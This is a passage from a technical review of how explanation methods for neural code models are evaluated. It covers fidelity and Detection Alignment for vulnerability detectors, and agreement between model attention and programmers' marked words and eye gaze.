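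This table shows fidelity and coverage of the fixing lines for the seven highest-scoring tokens on the SARD programs. The detector is SySeVR, a recurrent network. DeepLift compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input.

| Method | Fidelity | Coverage of fixing lines |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.65 | 0.19 |
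| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Random tokens | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Highest possible coverage | – | 0.86 |

LIME had by far the highest fidelity. DeepLift had half that fidelity but covered slightly more of the fixing lines. No method covered many more of these lines than random tokens did. On BigVul, coverage for this detector was 0.02–0.05, compared with 0.03 for random tokens and a maximum of 0.28.

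The results for graph detectors were similarly uneven. GradCAM, a gradient method, covered about 80% of the triggering lines for one detector, while the other four methods usually covered fewer than a random selection. For two real flaws in the networking tools tcpdump and curl, a detector correctly flagged the function, but none of the five methods highlighted the line that the developers later changed.

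If a detector relies on harmless code, a faithful explanation will highlight that code, so it can score high on fidelity but low on coverage. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for evaluating explanations of vulnerability detectors. That follows if the goal is to find flaws rather than to understand the detector.

To check whether harmless code affects predictions, they masked one to three randomly chosen parts of each program and looked at the cases where the label flipped to "not vulnerable". Across the seven detectors, 43–90% of these flips came from changes that touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line. However, most random changes miss the relevant lines anyway. If a tenth of a program is relevant, two randomly chosen parts will both miss it 81% of the time. So the result shows that harmless code can decide the label, but not that it matters more than the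 faulty code.

In their sufficiency test, keeping only a few randomly chosen statements preserved the prediction well on every graph detector and dataset. A rationale for such a detector could therefore pass a sufficiency test almost regardless of its content.

### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues wanted a single number for how well the lines behind a prediction match the faulty ones. Their measure, Detection Alignment (DA), adds up the token scores in each line and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. If r_l is the relevance of line l, and g_l is 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other, then:

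```
DA = Σ min(r_l, g_l) / Σ max(r_l, g_l)
```

This score is a version of Jaccard similarity that allows partial membership. It divides the total relevance of the faulty lines by the sum of the number of faulty lines and the total relevance of all other lines. It reaches its maximum of 1 only when every faulty line has full relevance and every other line has none. A vulnerable function that the detector misses scores 0.

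They fine-tuned three transformers (CodeBERT, LineVul and a small CodeT5) on three datasets (BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul) and tested all nine combinations on BigVul. LineVul trained on PrimeVul performed too poorly to be scored. These are the results for the other two training sets:

| Training data | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
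|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |

LineVul trained on BigVul had an F1 of 0.91, but its alignment was only 0.085 to 0.121, depending on the explanation method. Pintore and colleagues conclude that most correct predictions were due to harmless lines.

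The Devign rows cast doubt on that reading. About 1,000 of the 18,864 test functions are vulnerable, so a detector that labelled every function "vulnerable" would have an F1 of 0.10. CodeT5 trained on Devign did no better, yet had the highest alignment in the table. It probably benefited from the scoring rule, because a detector that flags almost everything misses few vulnerable functions and so gets few zeros.

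Missed functions may also explain part, but not all, of the very low alignment (0.011 or less) after training on PrimeVul. CodeBERT's F1 of 0.17 there means it found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. If its alignment on those had been about 0.12, as elsewhere, its average would have been around 0.01, not the reported 0.00002 to 0.0001.

### The score of an explanation that says nothing

An explanation that gives every line the same relevance contains no information about where the flaw is, so its alignment is a useful reference point. If all L lines have a relevance of 1 and v of them are faulty, the top of the fraction is v and the bottom is L:

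```
DA of uniform relevance = v / L
```

The score for uniform relevance equals the share of a function's lines that are faulty. According to Fu and Tantithamthavorn, the median share in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%, and the middle half of the functions lie between 2.5% and 20%. Uniform relevance therefore scores 0.07 for the median function.

The published alignment figures are averages, though, and the average share of faulty lines in a function must be higher than the median because some functions consist largely of them. The quartiles alone put this average between 7.4% and 32%. LineVul misses about 14% of vulnerable functions, which count as 0, so uniform relevance would give it a score between roughly 0.06 and 0.28. Its actual scores of 0.085 to 0.121 are near the lower end of that range, so they may be no better than the score for uniform relevance, and could be worse.

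This doesn't mean that the explanations contain no information, because alignment is low whenever relevance is spread over many lines, even if the faulty line ranks first. Consider a function of 14 lines with one at fault:

| Relevance of the faulty line | Relevance of each other line | Rank of the faulty line | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | First | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | First | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | Tied with all others | 0.07 |
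| 0.5 | 0.5 | Tied with all others | 0.07 |

An explanation that gives the faulty line twice the relevance of any other line has an alignment of only 0.13, about the same as LineVul's. Alignment was also low in the `strcpy` example from the introduction, at 0.04, because the faulty line had a relevance of 0.35 and the other lines had a total of 7.39. Even if the faulty line had had the maximum relevance of 1, the alignment would have been only 0.12.

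LineVul's attention scores have low alignment but fairly good rankings, partly because every line of ordinary code receives some attention. The total for harmless lines is therefore large even when a faulty line ranks near the top. Some of that attention may be appropriate. To recognise an overflow, a detector has to compare the line that copies the data with the line that sets the size of the memory, and the labels may mark only one of them.

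Long functions lower the scores further, because the detectors read at most 510 tokens of code and any faulty lines beyond that limit could not receive relevance. Of the 1,055 functions used for the measure, 426 were longer than the limit.

### Poor explanation or poor detector?

Suppose that a better measure still found low alignment. The explanation could be wrong about the detector, or the detector could be using the wrong lines:

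| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector uses the faulty lines** | High alignment | Usually low alignment |
| **Detector uses other lines** | Low alignment | Usually low alignment, sometimes high by chance |

Alignment scores are usually low if the detector relies on harmless lines, the explanation misidentifies the lines it relies on, or both. Alignment therefore can't show which explanation method is best. With LineVul trained on BigVul, first-layer attention scored higher than AttnLRP (0.121 versus 0.085), although Pintore and colleagues consider AttnLRP more reliable. If they are right, AttnLRP's lower score may more accurately reflect a detector that relies on harmless lines. They suggest first choosing a method using separate tests of explanation quality, which would help to tell whether a low score is due to the detector or the explanation.

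Another approach is to keep the explanation method and change the detector. Cheng and colleagues retrained a graph detector called Reveal on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs that differed mainly in the fixing lines. GradCAM's coverage of those lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68. The rise must have come from the change in detector, and the original detector was probably responsible for at least part of the earlier low coverage. But with PGExplainer, which learns a mask over the program graph, coverage fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

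Tests that use no explanations also suggest that the problem lies in the detectors. Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable SARD programs by hand, using fixes that differed from those in the dataset. The seven detectors classified only 10–32% of these repaired programs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points fewer than with the original fixes. They had apparently learned to recognise the usual fixes rather than what makes a program safe. Suneja and colleagues raised similar doubts about other detectors using signal-aware recall, which checks whether a flaw survives program reduction.

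These experiments used older networks and mostly synthetic code, so they can't answer the question for LineVul. A direct test would replace the faulty lines in each function with their fix and run LineVul again. If the probability of "vulnerable" falls sharply, the prediction depended on those lines, and an explanation that gives them little relevance has missed their influence. If the probability barely changes, the low relevance may be correct, although LineVul could also have used the faulty lines together with other evidence that was enough by itself.

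## Agreement with programmers

Researchers can check explanations of a vulnerability detector against past fixes, but most tasks have no such reference. When a model writes a function from a description, for example, there is no record of which words should have mattered, so researchers ask programmers or track their eye movements. Agreement between an explanation and these human data measures plausibility, and is less direct evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

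### Words that programmers marked

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, used 1,138 Python tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. Two experienced programmers on the team marked the words they considered essential in each task description. On average, they marked seven words in a description of about 30. Nearly half of the marked words described properties, such as "first" or "all", and most of the rest named operations or conditions. The two programmers agreed substantially with each other (a Cohen's κ of about 0.7), and a third, who labelled the HumanEval tasks independently, also agreed substantially with them.

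The researchers compared these words with the highest-scoring tokens from six models: GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. They tried twelve scoring methods:

- **Attention (six):** They summed the weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code.
- **Gradients (four):** They computed saliency and input-times-gradient at the same two stages.
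- **Perturbation (two):** One method was SHAP, with 50 altered prompts per task. The other, masked replacement, swaps each word for the best guess of the language model BERT, has the code model write the program again, and measures how much the text of the program changes.

Only the perturbation methods work on GPT-4, whose parameters are private. The table gives F1 in percent for the top five and then the top ten tokens. With seven marked words, a perfect list would score 83% for the top five and 82% for the top ten.

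| Method | InCoder | CodeGen | CodeParrot | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked replacement | 44.3 / 50.8 | 47.1 / 52.0 | 46.9 / 52.3 | 45.2 / 51.0 | 30.0 / 46.0 |
| SHAP | 30.9 / 41.8 | 30.0 / 41.1 | 30.2 / 40.9 | 30.3 / 41.7 | 31.7 / 42.9 |
| Input-times-gradient, writing | 30.7 / 41.6 | 39.5 / 49.2 | 50.6 / 56.7 | 36.9 / 47.4 | – |
| Attention, first layer, reading | 41.5 / 57.8 | 9.0 / 32.0 | 30.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 27.2 | – |
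| Attention, last layer, reading | 35.6 / 50.4 | 28.6 / 47.4 | 51.7 / 60.8 | 7.8 / 32.8 | – |

Kou and colleagues conclude that models consistently attend to different words than programmers do, but the measured overlap depends heavily on the scoring method. On the same tasks, GPT-J's top-five overlap with programmers is 6% by first-layer attention and 45% by masked replacement. For CodeParrot, moving from the first layer to the last raises the overlap from 30.3% to 51.7%. A low figure may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the model.

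The attention figures may be very low because early tokens tend to collect extra attention. In the paper's five examples of coding errors, every task description opens with "Write a function" or "Write a python function". Programmers had little reason to mark these words, but they could fill a top-five list based on attention.

### Does perturbation agree best?

Kou and colleagues also conclude that perturbation methods agree best with programmers overall. Averaged over the five open models, masked replacement had the highest F1, at 45.7% for the top five tokens and 51.4% for the top ten. The best gradient method, input-times-gradient during writing, reached 38.3% and 47.9%.

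Masked replacement did not lead in every comparison. In the top ten, some form of attention scored higher for three of the five open models: CodeParrot's last layer (60.8% against 52.3%), InCoder's first layer (57.8% against 50.8%) and PolyCoder's first layer (51.3% against 51.0%). Input-times-gradient was also ahead of masked replacement in the top ten on Krippendorff's alpha (0.31 against 0.26), a second measure of agreement that is 0 when there is none.

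SHAP, the other perturbation method, did worse than every gradient method on average for the top five and the top ten. For CodeGen, its precision was 33.0% in the top five, 32.9% in the top ten and 33.0% in the top twenty. Masked replacement's precision fell from 51.8% to 41.8% to 36.8%, as expected of a ranking that puts the marked words first. A random order would produce flat precision like SHAP's, though SHAP's alpha was slightly above zero. Fifty altered prompts may have been too few for stable scores.

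BERT may account for part of masked replacement's agreement with programmers. If the method masks "a" or "to", BERT will often guess the original word, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the code model's output is repeatable, the program also stays the same, and the word scores zero whether or not the model uses it. Programmers rarely mark such words either. This would help explain why the five open models, which differ greatly in skill, all scored between 44% and 47% in the top five. It could also explain GPT-4's lower 30%, if its programs varied between runs even with an unchanged prompt.

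Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models have developed a different way of reasoning. GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks. Its agreement with programmers was the lowest when measured by masked replacement, but slightly higher than that of the other five models when measured by SHAP. CodeParrot had the highest overlap in the table but solved only 3.6% of the tasks. Neither result supports using agreement with programmers as a sign of a model's skill.

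### Errors and preferences

To see whether attention could explain mistakes, Kou and colleagues examined 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, using the masked-replacement scores. They judged that the scores explained 57 of them (27%):

| Pattern | Programs |
|---|---|
| The model attended to the right word but misunderstood it | 25 |
| It missed a word describing an operation or a piece of data | 13 |
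| It missed a data type | 7 |
| It missed a condition | 6 |
| It missed the operation itself | 6 |

One task asked for strings with an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's program required at least one "b", and none of the words "followed by zero or more" had a high score. The largest group of cases is less persuasive. For example, when asked for the *n*th Bell number, CodeGen wrote a factorial function even though "bell" scored high, so the score identified the difficult word but didn't show that CodeGen had misunderstood it.

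That leaves 32 programs (15%) in which the model seemed to miss something. The researchers did not check how often correct programs had the same gaps. CodeGen's top ten left out 31% of the marked words on average across all tasks, so many correct programs probably had them too. For GPT-4, the scores explained only three of the 39 errors.

Kou and colleagues asked 22 students to rate highlighted task descriptions shown next to code that CodeGen had written. Each student saw eight tasks, with each method's top ten tokens highlighted for SHAP, input-times-gradient and attention. On a seven-point scale of how well the highlights matched the student's own attention, SHAP averaged 5.13, input-times-gradient 4.59 and attention 3.62. Students also rated SHAP highest for explaining why the code was right or wrong, and for how much they would want to see it in practice.

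The preference for SHAP is odd because SHAP matched the marked words less well than input-times-gradient on the same model (41.1% against 49.2% in the top ten). The eight tasks may not have been typical, or the students may have cared about different words than the two labellers did. The study did not include masked replacement, the method with the best overlap, so we don't know whether the students would have preferred SHAP to it. As in FeatureSHAP's survey, the ratings measure plausibility.

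### Where programmers look

Eye tracking records what people look at as they work, unlike marking words, which is a deliberate judgement. In *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 27 programmers who read 68 Java methods and wrote a short summary of each. They averaged the number and duration of fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in information, for every name, literal and other element of the syntax tree except brackets and semicolons.

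Six models summarised the same methods: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 with and without human-written examples in the prompt, StarCoder, Code Llama and the older transformer NeuralCodeSum. Li and colleagues used SHAP to measure how much each code token affected each word of the summary, then added up the absolute values and compared the resulting ranking with the programmers' fixations.

Each model's correlation with each gaze measure was statistically significant for at most 22% of the methods. The averages of these significant correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.01, though individual values tended to be near 0.5 or −0.5. Because the averages exclude the weak correlations, they are a poor guide to a typical method. Any two models correlated significantly with each other on 85% of the methods, with averages of 0.55 to 0.76. The models relied more than people did on comments, return values and literals, and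 less on method calls.

Agreement with gaze also did not correlate significantly with the summaries' accuracy, completeness, conciseness or readability, with all correlations between −0.13 and 0.13. This test also used only the methods with significant correlations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be a poor measure of what a model focuses on when it summarises code, or that models may reason about code differently from people, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Gaze is also an imperfect record of what a person used, since a programmer may stare at a confusing line that contributes nothing to the summary. SHAP divides credit among the occurrences of a repeated name, while a reader may look mainly at the first.

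Programmers also differ from one another in where they look. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, used data from three earlier experiments to compare each programmer's gaze with that of the others. The rank correlations were 0.46 and 0.38 in the two experiments on describing Java code and 0.29 in the one on finding bugs in C. Even a model that used code exactly as one programmer does would therefore have a correlation with other programmers far below 1. Li and colleagues' figures are low even compared with these, though the two studies calculated their averages differently.

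### Earlier studies and recent successors

The first comparisons used attention weights. *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021) asked whether models that summarise code might be "right for the wrong reason". Two later studies found moderate agreement:

| Study | Task and people | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022), in *Follow-up Attention* | Questions about code, 25 developers, eye tracking | CodeGen 0.22, InCoder 0.20, GPT-J 0.04 |
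| Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023), in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* | Bug fixing, 27 developers, blurred code that the cursor reveals | SequenceR 0.35, Recoder 0.44 |

In the bug-fixing study, developers correlated with each other at 0.56, and Recoder came fairly close to that. But such a correlation can miss differences that matter for the task. Recoder put only about 13% of its attention on the faulty line, while developers put 37% of theirs there. Fewer than 3% of the two models' patches were correct, compared with 67% of the developers' fixes.

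Paltenghi and colleagues found that early layers predicted developers' next line better than late ones, but Kou and colleagues recommended the last layer. The two studies used different tasks, and neither result shows which layer gives the more faithful explanation.

No later study seems to have repeated Kou and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods on current models. The closest is *CogAdapt* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which compared Qwen3-Coder-30B and GLM-4.7-Flash with the gaze and brain activity of 37 people reading Java. The median correlation with gaze was 0.24 for Qwen and 0.20 for GLM. However, the study measured how much each model's internal state changed at each token, and a token can change that state a lot without affecting the prediction.

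Su and McMillan prompted two small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict the next five tokens a programmer would look at while reading. About 4–5% of their predictions were correct, compared with 22% for a 350-million-parameter model that the researchers had trained on gaze data. This low accuracy doesn't show which tokens the commercial models themselves use.

### What agreement can show

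A faithful explanation of a model that relies on odd cues will look wrong to a programmer. *Droid* (2025) describes detectors that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code. Gradient scores highlighted long comments, consecutive blank lines and extra spaces. Few programmers would name blank lines as evidence, but a separate classifier built on measured features of the code responded to them in a similar way. The explanation may well describe the detector accurately, but it would do poorly on a test of agreement with programmers.

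An unfaithful explanation can also look right. Suppose a programmer marks "sort", "list", "descending" and "order" in the invented task "Write a function to sort a list in descending order". A rule that skips the first word and all articles and prepositions selects those four words plus "function", for an F1 of 0.89. That is higher than any result in the table above, but the rule never runs the model, so it would select the same words for a network with random parameters.

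Agreement with programmers, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. The same problem affects CodeQ's survey and the comparisons of greedy rationales that use annotated prose passages. It also limits claims about the models. Liu and colleagues conclude from SHAP scores that program-generation models overlook critical tokens, but this assumes that the scores are faithful and that people have correctly identified the critical tokens.

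Agreement with programmers is more informative once a separate test supports the explanation. For example, if an explanation oddly highlights blank lines, and removing those lines flips the detector's label, the developer knows that the highlight was accurate and that the detector has a flaw.

### Reasons to measure it anyway

A developer can use disagreement between the scores and programmers to decide where to look. In the example with zero or more "b"s, the score is low, so the developer could state the condition more prominently and see whether the program changes. The scores are useful for this even if they are often wrong, because each check takes only one more run.

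The argument that agreement with programmers increases trust is less settled. Kou and colleagues cite research, much of it on images, in which people trusted models more when the models attended to the same things they did. In their own study, 14 of the 22 students still lacked trust in the model, CodeGen, after seeing the highlights, which was reasonable because it solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Some students asked which words of the description had produced which parts of the code, which a single set of highlights can't show. Greater trust would also be of doubtful value if it came from explanations that only looked right.

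Human attention may also help to train better models. Kou and colleagues propose penalising a model when its attention departs from that of programmers. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) describes a way to reward the model CodeT5 according to programmers' fixations. In *EyeLayer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a small module, trained partly on gaze data, to five models that summarise code. The module raised the models' scores on BLEU-4, a standard measure of text overlap, by up to 13%.

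Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EyeMulator*, gave more weight during training to the kinds of token that programmers look at. Six models with one to three billion parameters improved on completion, translation and summarisation, though the researchers selected the reported runs from several. In one control using Llama for code completion, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.4% with random weights and to 85.1% with gaze-based ones, so about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on gaze. In four other comparisons, random weights did 7–20% worse than gaze-based ones.

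CogAdapt's results are similarly mixed. On one benchmark, Qwen solved 18.9% of the programming problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.7% with the full CogAdapt method. Without the gaze-based weights, it still solved 28.6%, or two fewer problems out of 175. Removing the weights made no difference for Qwen on a second benchmark, while GLM solved four fewer problems on each benchmark without them.

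Better performance also doesn't require more human-like attention. Llama's attention barely changed on the measures that the EyeMulator study reports. Su and McMillan trained a model's attention weights to match programmers' gaze directly, and on two of three datasets the weights then agreed with programmers more closely than programmers agreed with each other. Because the training objective produces this agreement, a developer can't count it as independent evidence that the weights explain the model's predictions.
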